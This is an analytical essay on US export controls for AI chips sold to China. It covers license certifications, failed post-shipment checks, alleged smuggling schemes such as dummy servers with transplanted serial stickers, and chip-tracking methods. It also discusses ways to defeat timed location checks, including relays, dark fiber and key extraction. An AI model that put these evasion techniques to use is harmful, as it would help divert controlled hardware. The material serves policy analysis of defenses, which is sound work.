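| What the exporter certifies or supplies | What anyone can confirm before shipment | What depends on conduct in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The number of these chips already shipped to US customers, and the chip's specifications | All of it | Nothing |
| 2. The exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from US customers | Current supply, from sales and production data | Nothing, though the exporter must keep its word later |
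| 3. The TPP sent to China and Macau is at most 50 percent of that shipped to US customers for use there | All of it | Nothing |
| 4. The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and no blacklisted or military party will take part or get remote access | Whether the named parties are blacklisted | The actual use, and who gets access |
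| 5. A description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) checks against unauthorized remote access | That the description exists | Whether the buyer carries out the checks |
| 6. A list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is | The names on the list | Who actually logs in |
| 7. A buyer that rents out computing power will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission, or give forbidden parties remote access to algorithms trained on them | Nothing | All of it |
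| 8. A description of the buyer's physical security | That the description exists, and perhaps the site itself | Whether the security continues |
| 9. An independent US laboratory will test every shipment | All of it | Nothing |

Officials can check in advance the promises that protect American customers and limit how powerful the chips are, but the promises about misuse depend almost entirely on what the buyer does later.

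The laboratory test is the best-designed check in the rule. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample, but it chooses the sample itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it must then find another. Britain's monitors in Jordan were never that independent. But the laboratory examines only the chips and does not check the buyers. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that testing would verify the chips' "performance and security", but the rule only requires the laboratory to confirm technical capabilities such as processing performance and memory bandwidth.

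BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, and says it will do so routinely. But none of the nine certifications commits the Chinese buyer to report its inventory after delivery or to admit American inspectors, as a validated end user must. BIS could add such terms to an individual license. It expected about a hundred more license applications a year and estimated that they would take 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. Such estimates tend to be low, but 17 minutes is not enough time to investigate a Chinese cloud company's customers.

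### How specific the promises are

The 50 percent cap is very specific about the product, the unit of measurement, the comparison and the period, so an auditor with the exporter's sales records could check whether the exporter had met it. The promise about military use is reasonably specific too, since the regulations define military end uses and users.

The KYC promise is much weaker. When BIS introduced the rule, it wrote that the buyer would use "rigorous" procedures to screen its customers. But the certification only requires the exporter to obtain and submit a description of those procedures. BIS can refuse a license if the description is poor, but the rule sets no minimum standard. Tunisia's reply to Italy about Saadi had a similar weakness.

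The limit on transferring weights has a different gap. As worded, it applies where the buyer or end user rents out computing power to others. A Chinese AI company that uses the chips only for itself could train a model and publish its weights for anyone to download, including the army, without breaking the seventh certification. It is debatable whether that would break the fourth, which rules out military use of the chips, because the army would be using the model and not the chips.

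### Whether a Chinese company could refuse its government

The exporter signs all nine certifications, including those about conduct in China. Nvidia can vouch for its own sales figures, but it has no authority over the staff of a Chinese data center. BIS can partly solve this by imposing license conditions on the buyer, who controls the data center. BIS would still need to know whether the buyer could refuse demands from the Chinese state.

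Several Chinese laws might prevent a Chinese cloud provider from keeping its promises to an exporter. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 may be a bigger obstacle. It forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory restrictions that a foreign state imposes on Chinese companies or citizens, and allows the victims to sue. A provider that turned away a customer because BIS had blacklisted it would keep its promise to the exporter but might break Chinese law. The Data Security Law, also from 2021, would require the provider to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement agency, so it might not be free to show BIS its customer records either.

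Official practice is consistent with this. Covington reported that in January 2026, as BIS was starting to allow H200 sales, Chinese officials told several companies that they would not approve imports except in special cases, such as for research institutions. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a US official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". Beijing was by then preparing to let its AI companies buy some. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought that it wanted to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training models while still pursuing self-sufficiency. In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that most of the H200s that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

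Chinese officials decided whether some of the country's largest technology companies could buy the chips. Controlling imports is an ordinary government power, and the United States was controlling exports of the same chips. Still, Beijing's control over these purchases makes it hard to believe that a company could stop it from handing the company's chips to the army, though it does not show that Beijing would do so.

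Chinese officials reject this account. Premier Li Keqiang told reporters in March 2019 that making companies spy on other countries was not consistent with Chinese law, and that China had not done it and would not. Defenders of the intelligence law add that it requires agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organizations, a provision critics tend to leave out. They note that American law can also compel companies to help with surveillance. Beijing complains more broadly that Washington stretches the meaning of national security to hold back China's development.

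The reply has some merit. The duty to cooperate applies only "in accordance with the law", and most companies that want H200s presumably want them for commercial work. But Li was answering a question about spying abroad. If the Chinese army used a Chinese data center for its own research, that wouldn't be spying abroad, and it would probably be legal in China. His answer therefore doesn't cover the use that worries BIS.

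The comparison with American law also leaves out a company's ability to resist. In 2016 Apple fought in open court against an FBI order to help unlock a terrorist's iPhone. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing that to the Ministry of State Security, and the duty of secrecy might even prevent it from warning the exporter. A Chinese cloud company may therefore sincerely intend to keep its promise and be unable to. The European Court of Human Rights saw a similar problem with India's promise about Chahal.

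A promise from the Chinese government would be worth more on this point. The PRC End-User Statement already carries an official seal, but it only records who the end user is and what the chips are for. The Ministry of Commerce does not command the army or the intelligence services, so even a fuller promise from the ministry might bind them no better than the Afghan defense minister's memorandum bound the intelligence service that held Britain's prisoners.

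## How checks on exported chips were defeated

BIS officers check on exported chips by visiting buyers abroad, which the agency calls post-shipment verification. These visits serve roughly the same purpose as the Adaleh Centre's visits to Abu Qatada, and some have failed in the same ways as visits to detainees.

### Few visits, and some that nobody made

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers all 642 verification visits that BIS approved in China and Hong Kong in the five years to September 2024. The auditors checked BIS's case database to see whether officers had made the visits and what BIS had done about the results, and they interviewed the staff responsible.

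American exporters made about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in those five years. The auditors say that less than 1 percent of exported items were checked each year, but the share was far smaller than that. BIS checked about one export in 14,600 over the period, and one in 8,000 in 2023, the year with the highest coverage. These figures include exports of every kind, most of which there is little reason to inspect. BIS staff choose shipments and buyers that look risky, so AI chips are probably much more likely to be checked, but the auditors did not calculate a rate for them.

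BIS had left 99 of the 642 cases open, and no officer had visited in 23 of them. In most of the other 76, an officer had visited, but the specialist handling the case had yet to rate the result and pass it to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for this after a good result and five after a bad one. Half of the 76 cases had been open for more than a year.

A bad result can mean that the officer found signs of diversion or could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate. BIS is then supposed to put the company on a watch list, which it uses to screen later license applications. In 13 cases it had not done so, and in five it had not opened a preliminary investigation. A buyer could therefore order more goods without extra scrutiny even after an officer had found something wrong. This resembles Sweden's handling of its ambassador's first report on Agiza,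 although BIS seems to have been careless, while Sweden held the report back on purpose.

BIS's managers learned of the open cases from the auditors. The database does not send reminders, so a supervisor had to check the cases one by one. The 23 missed visits involved goods worth $1.75 million, less than the price of eight servers in the Thai order. BIS had the descriptions of the goods blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included any chips.

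BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to track each verification from approval to closure and to report regularly to a senior official. It disputed the finding that it had not done enough to enforce export controls, arguing that the auditors had examined only one part of its enforcement. This objection is reasonable, since undercover agents and searches of shipping records have also exposed smugglers. The auditors replied that visits are BIS's main way of confirming that nobody has diverted the goods. BIS also blamed the previous administration, but the first of the five years fell in President Trump's first term. In May 2026 the same auditors had reported similar weaknesses in BIS's enforcement of controls on Russia and Belarus.

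### Visits inside China

Under a 2004 understanding between the US and Chinese governments, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges BIS officers' visits in mainland China, and its officials accompany them. The same ministry seals the PRC End-User Statement, so it vouches for a buyer and later helps organize the visit that checks the buyer's assurances. The buyer also knows in advance that the officer is coming.

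BIS can press for checks by cutting off exports to companies it cannot check. In October 2022 it adopted a policy of restricting exports to foreign companies whose governments prevent checks for 60 days, with harsher restrictions if the obstruction continues. Verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 the next year. The policy and the end of China's pandemic restrictions probably both contributed to the increase.

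Some Chinese scholars object to this kind of scrutiny in principle. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) criticizes a draft BIS rule that would have made large buyers in many countries disclose what their data centers were for, who rented the computing power and how customers' models were built. It calls this "a largely one-way transparency requirement" and argues that sending American officials into foreign data centers to inspect servers and read operating logs challenges the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. A company that refused to disclose its customers would get no chips, and one that agreed might lose the customers' trust.

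The US government withdrew the draft in March 2026, and the scholars were writing mainly about data centers in Europe and Southeast Asia, but a Chinese official could say much the same about visits in China. The commercial cost they describe is real, and the transparency is one-way, since no Chinese officer inspects American data centers. But these objections don't make an unchecked promise more credible. Algeria also refused outside monitors, and a British tribunal eventually rejected its assurances because there was no reliable way to check them. If a country keeps foreign inspectors out, as it is entitled to do, the United States is entitled to withhold its chips.

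### The dummy servers

The most elaborate known attempt to fool an inspector allegedly took place in Southeast Asia. The indictment of Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun, AsiaOne reports, alleges that Company-1 posed as the end user of $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in a scheme that began around October 2023.

By fiscal 2024 Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). In January 2025, when Washington announced tighter rules starting in May, Liaw texted one of Company-1's executives: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" In March the executive sent Liaw a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote that he was very concerned. Liaw reassured him and kept asking about orders.

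Liaw and Chang got the compliance staff's holds on shipments removed, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Three inspections followed.

In late 2024 the compliance team audited Company-1. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who was a Super Micro employee, to do the work.

In August 2025 Super Micro ordered a stricter audit, so Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working dummies in Super Micro boxes. Sun estimated that the job would need about 100 people, forklift operators, catering and a shuttle bus to the hotel. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was elsewhere, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun reported that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

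Before a Commerce Department officer came to carry out a post-shipment verification in December 2025, Sun and a broker brought out some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers, attached them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them, and the US Department of Justice published the images in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. When the officer arrived, Sun introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummies over the whole scheme.

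If the officer checked by counting boxes and comparing serial numbers with a list, a smuggler with the right stickers would pass as easily as an honest buyer. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have been a better test, because the dummies did not work.

BIS had reason to expect copied serial numbers. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that smugglers who received notice of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers and attached them to other machines. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a committee of the US House of Representatives about the investigation in 2025.

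We can't tell from the published accounts whether the officer was fooled. BIS had put its own hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 well before prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026, so it may already have been suspicious when the officer visited.

### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors, to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment had not included the obstruction count. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027.

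His plea establishes that there was a conspiracy to divert the servers and that he took part in it, but not what Liaw knew or that every detail about text messages and shuttle buses is right. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. It did so after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro, and argued that the documents might help the defense. Constantin reports that Chang has not appeared in court.

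Super Micro announced in August 2026 that its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company had dismissed several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules, but gave few details. Authorities in Taiwan had detained four of its employees for questioning in July.

The company's earlier record should make an outsider cautious about its internal checks. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. In 2024 one of its directors reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. If the prosecutors are right, Company-1 was already sending servers to China.

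Compliance staff are usually junior to the executives whose sales they examine. Liaw sat on Super Micro's board, and a hold on a shipment gives little protection if a director can get it lifted. The equivalent in the detainee cases would be British embassy staff helping Jordan to hide bruises on Abu Qatada. Courts had no reason to consider that possibility, but anyone who relies on a seller's checks should consider whether the seller's own executives could be undermining them.

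### Chips sold inside the United States

BIS can carry out a post-shipment verification only if it knows about the export. Smugglers can avoid the check by pretending to buy the chips for use in the United States and then exporting them under another name.

Alan Hsu, a businessman near Houston, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, and they falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million from China helped pay for the scheme. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* made his plea public that December. It also announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper and charges against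 two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, which are so far only allegations.

Tyler Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Yuan, gives the most detail. The smugglers allegedly obtained chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where no license was needed. On May 12, 2025, an undercover agent visited a warehouse in New Jersey and saw two men covering Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not seem to exist. One of the men told the agent in Mandarin that the relabeling was for "export purposes".

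The paperwork was just as misleading. A New York shipping company had filed export declarations for "adapters" that it said needed no license. It gave a freight depot near Toronto airport as the destination and left the box for the product's export-control code blank. Some of the filings named a Colorado company whose address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. Exporters write these declarations themselves, and a box of adapters bound for Canada would not prompt BIS to visit the recipient.

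Agents removed about $30 million worth of equipment from the warehouse. The equipment's owners thought the undercover agent had stolen it and offered him $1 million for its return, but wanted to check the goods first. Yuan allegedly helped arrange six inspectors, who opened every box and compared the contents with an inventory and photographs of the altered labels. By the prosecutors' account, this inspection was much more careful than Super Micro's audit of Company-1 in August. The smugglers paid, and BIS detained the equipment when their trucks came for it the next morning.

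Judge Kenneth Hoyt has postponed Gong and Yuan's trial without setting a new date, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Prosecutors point out that nobody had a license for those chips at the time of the alleged scheme. In June 2026, Hoyt withdrew an order requiring the government to hand over internal White House records about the policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

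Newer cases are at least as large. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

### Shell companies, universities and missing chips

Smaller schemes rely on buyers with no obvious use for the chips. Prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake real estate company in Tampa, Florida, and used it to ship 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further shipments, according to Fortune (2026). A real estate company ordering hundreds of AI chips should alarm a seller as much as the small bakery in BIS's list of red flags.

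C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for traces of such deals in public records. Its analysts found three routes:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts with suppliers that lacked credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.
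- Fifty shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, has a tangled ownership structure, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The first two sums are tiny compared with the one in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips that official documents or trade data named explicitly, so its count would miss chips that smugglers declared as adapters. The university purchases are still informative because they involve the kind of user that American controls are meant to exclude, and the buyers do not seem to have hidden the purchases from their own government.

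Megaspeed is harder to judge. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation. Comparing the number bought with the number on site is a much stronger check than confirming that some servers are present, and Nvidia could do it because it had sold the chips and could also count them.

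A seller who checks only the buyer's address can also miss who owns the buyer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or reselling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

### How many chips got through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, gives the most thorough estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimates that about 466,000 chips were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 211,000 and 1,086,000. Many were newer and more powerful than the H100, so the total was equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers use remotely in other countries.

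Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It guessed that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

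Second, they estimated sales inside China. Journalists had interviewed dozens of dealers there, and the researchers multiplied a plausible number of dealers by a plausible number of chips per dealer. They added an allowance for chips that buyers had brought in without a dealer. This method gave the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 for the first. The published figure comes from a weighted average of the two.

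The two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, though both draw on some of the same news reports. Earlier estimates provide less independent support than they seem to. In CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China in 2024, and Epoch AI gives their middle figure as 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk later started from their number to reach its own estimate of 378,000 chips over two years. Epoch AI also took much of its second method from Grunewald and Fist.

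The first method also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for almost 90 percent of the documented total. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, but they specify only $510 million worth. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went there. I would therefore treat 466,000 as a rough middle value and put more trust in the lower end of the range. Even 211,000 chips would be far more than a few students could smuggle in suitcases.

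### Four ways a check fails

| Failure | What happened | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong buyer | The named customer was a front, or was buying for somebody else | Company-1, the Tampa real estate company, the intermediaries in Operation Gatekeeper |
| Wrong place | The chips reached the declared country and then moved on | Company-1, the shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, perhaps Megaspeed |
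| False evidence | Somebody forged the papers, labels or goods that a checker relied on | The false leases and dummy servers, the "SANDKYAN" labels |
| No visit | Nobody went to look, or nobody acted on the result | The 23 missed verifications, the 13 companies left off the watch list, chips bought inside the United States |

A warehouse visit can directly catch only the second failure, and only if there is no false evidence. To catch the first, the seller has to investigate the buyer's ownership and business before anything ships. More visits would deal with the fourth, and BIS could fairly cheaply stop losing track of the visits it has already approved.

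False evidence is the most serious failure by value, since the Super Micro case alone makes up half of Epoch AI's documented total. Electronic authentication of chips might eventually make stickers irrelevant, but inspectors can already help expose dummies by asking why the servers are still in boxes. AI chips are expensive, in short supply, and lose value as newer ones appear, so a company that has bought $2.5 billion worth of servers for its own use should have most of them running in data centers, with electricity bills and customers. Some stock in a warehouse is normal, particularly just after a delivery. But prosecutors say that Company-1 never had the capacity to store or use what it was buying, and an auditor who asked to see the servers running, instead of counting 2,107 boxes, would probably have discovered this.

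## What can be verified about a chip after export

If Super Micro's auditors had insisted on seeing Company-1's servers running, they would have learned where the servers were, but not who was using them or for what. An end-use assurance often covers location, user and use, so anyone relying on one needs separate evidence for each.

Avellar and co-author Erich Grunewald rated ten methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year.

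| Claim | Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Location | On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Location | Remote inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup |
| Location | Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Location | Short-notice return of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive |
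| Location | Delay-based location check | High | Not invasive |
| User | Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| User | Independent audit of the seller's KYC checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Use | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive |
| Use | Audit of the computing capacity a cloud provider sold | Medium | Relatively invasive |

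A high rating means that even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would find the method difficult to evade. A sophisticated smuggler could evade a method rated medium, and a moderately resourced smuggler acting alone could evade one rated low. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments rather than test results.

### Inspections, video and returned chips

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the inspector a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspector then compares a random sample of chips with the list. With the Super Micro indictment in mind, Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors should check the staff's credentials, make sure that the equipment works and look for stickers that somebody has moved. An inspector who did all this would be hard to fool, but visits take a lot of labor, so they would keep them for high-risk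 exports.

Inspectors also see only the sites they know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine visits to nuclear facilities in Iraq, and it missed a secret weapons program. A chip buyer with one declared data center and one hidden warehouse could pass inspection in the same way, unless the inspector knows how many chips it has bought in total.

National trade statistics can show diversion that site visits miss. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the figures don't identify the companies involved.

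Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, and AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a nonexistent data center. An auditor can make faking harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. Fixed cameras can carry a cryptographic certificate that proves which device took the pictures, and a company can place each camera in view of another that would film any tampering.

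Under a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This would cause little extra disruption at a large data center, which already replaces faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing center found that technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. A smuggler might be able to fly a few chips back from China in two days, but would have to find the right ones, take them out of their servers and get them through customs. BIS would first need a registry of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake.

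*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is less favorable to these substitutes for a visit. Its researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They judged that returned chips and video both fell short on security, and that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria.

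### How many chips to check

An inspector does not need to look at every chip. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a buyer's chips has gone, and that the inspector asks for *n* chips, chosen at random from a complete list of serial numbers. Each request has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

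If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 100 requests give a 63 percent chance of finding a missing chip, and about 300 give a 95 percent chance. Those 300 requests are enough whether the buyer has 10,000 chips or 500,000, but they would be a much heavier burden for a buyer with only 2,000.

The formula assumes that an inspector always notices when a chip selected for checking is missing. A forged serial number breaks this assumption, because the inspector finds something in the right place with the right label. If the inspector recognizes a forgery only with probability *d*, the chance of catching the buyer falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. The table shows how many checks are then needed to raise that chance to 95 percent.

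| Share of chips missing | Checks needed if the inspector always notices | Checks needed if the inspector notices one forgery in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 5 | 59 |
| 10 percent | 29 | 299 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 29,956 |

Checking more units does not help if the inspector never notices a forgery. If Super Micro's audit of Company-1 could not distinguish dummy servers from real ones, checking more than 2,000 units gave no more assurance that the servers were real than checking one.

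Attestation can restore the original odds. Each modern AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks that the signature belongs to the chip on the list. A dummy with a sticker cannot produce the signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a quick screen by serial number, confirmed by attestation, which works only if the chip is switched on.

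Even then, a dummy connected to the internet could forward the random number to the real chip in Shanghai and return a valid signature. To rule this out, an inspector could disconnect the server from outside networks or time the reply.

### Timing the reply

The same timing trick makes it possible to check a chip from another country. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, explains the method in detail. It works in four steps:

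1. A trusted computer in a known place, known as a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, to make sure that the right chip replied.
4. The server works out the greatest distance that the signal could have covered in that time.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. A signal can therefore cover at most about 1,000 km in a 5-millisecond round trip, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. Detours and the time the chip spends signing can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

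IAPS gives an example, using real network measurements, in which a chip is supposed to be in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message between the two cities takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and makes it very unlikely to be in China. If the chip is in Shanghai instead, the message takes 24.24 milliseconds, and the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes both Shanghai and Tokyo.

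A fast reply can therefore clear a chip, but a slow reply does not prove smuggling, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. Messages between Seoul and Shanghai take about as long as those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times farther away. IAPS suggests setting a time limit and treating any chip that misses it as possibly in a forbidden country until someone investigates.

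Satellite navigation would be much more precise, but GPS signals often do not reach inside data centers, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that can fake them.

The landmark servers needed to verify chip locations would cost relatively little. IAPS estimated that a few dozen would be enough, for less than $1 million in total over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the price of 60 servers in the Thai order.

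### Ways around the timer

A smuggler might set up a relay in the approved country to answer for a chip in China. The relay cannot forge the signature, so it has to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for a reply. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal through fiber needs at least 20 milliseconds to get there and back. If a landmark in Singapore requires a reply within 5 milliseconds, the relay's reply will arrive too late.

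The relay could succeed if regulators set a generous time limit to allow for slow connections. A smuggler can save time by renting "dark fiber", spare cable that carries no other traffic and avoids the internet's detours. IAPS estimated that a single strand between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The cities are only about 100 km apart, so it would be hard to tell them apart even with a strict limit.

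Laser and radio signals are faster still, travelling through air or space at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator could use that speed in the calculation, but it would then place the Tokyo chip only within 1,400 km of Osaka, a radius that reaches northeastern China. IAPS thought that such a strict calculation might fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are in more than half of cases.

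A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key could copy it to a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer location checks instantly, without relaying them to the chip in Shanghai. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to do this. It proposes identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead, and reports up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests.

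The landmark servers are another target, since whoever controls one can report a false time. IAPS cites research in which attackers who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Regulators can reduce this risk by keeping landmarks out of China, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a protocol that tolerates a certain share of compromised servers. But if a chip can pass the check with a fast reply to one landmark, an attacker needs to control only that landmark.

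A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so the method does not cover shipping and storage. Timing replies could not have tracked Company-1's servers while they were allegedly being shipped to China in unmarked boxes. Some months later, it could have shown that thousands of servers had never replied from Southeast Asia, but officials would have needed a list of the chips and a deadline for each one's first reply.

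Other methods track chips in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. Chip companies have also sent employees to follow a production run to its destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Sending employees is expensive, and they may be dishonest.

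Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge several of these weaknesses, so their high rating for delay-based checks seems generous by their own definition. A buyer with a state's resources could probably extract keys or attack landmarks. IAPS made a more modest claim, comparing an imperfect system to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail but not a determined sender. The method should work much better against brokers and shell companies. The smugglers whom prosecutors have charged mostly relied on false papers and new labels, neither of which would help them fake a timed signature.

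CSET also expects delay-based checks to raise smugglers' costs and produce leads that physical inspections can follow up. Its researchers compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. That result depends on what the researchers assumed about smugglers, and nobody yet knows how smugglers would adapt. CSET warns that the shortcomings of delay-based checks have received too little attention.

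### Who controls the chip

A chip's secret key identifies the chip but not its owner. If a Chinese company quietly buys the firm that runs a data center in Singapore, the chips stay where they are and pass every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this a central objection to tracking, because a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

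Checks on control mostly take place before the sale. Avellar and Grunewald propose an enhanced check for high-risk orders, in which the seller would collect the buyer's registration number, its ultimate owners and their shares, its directors and the addresses of its data centers. The seller would compare the names with US government blacklists, probably using commercial software that searches company filings. The software can only find owners who appear in its data, so it may miss a carefully hidden one. The check also covers only the buyer's ownership on the day of the sale, which can change the next day.

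An independent auditor would then confirm that the seller had done these checks properly. This would address a weakness in the Super Micro case, in which the auditor was allegedly a friendly employee. BIS could compare the audit reports with shipping records to find large customers without a report. But BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors, and an audit of the seller's checks would not establish that the buyer had answered truthfully.

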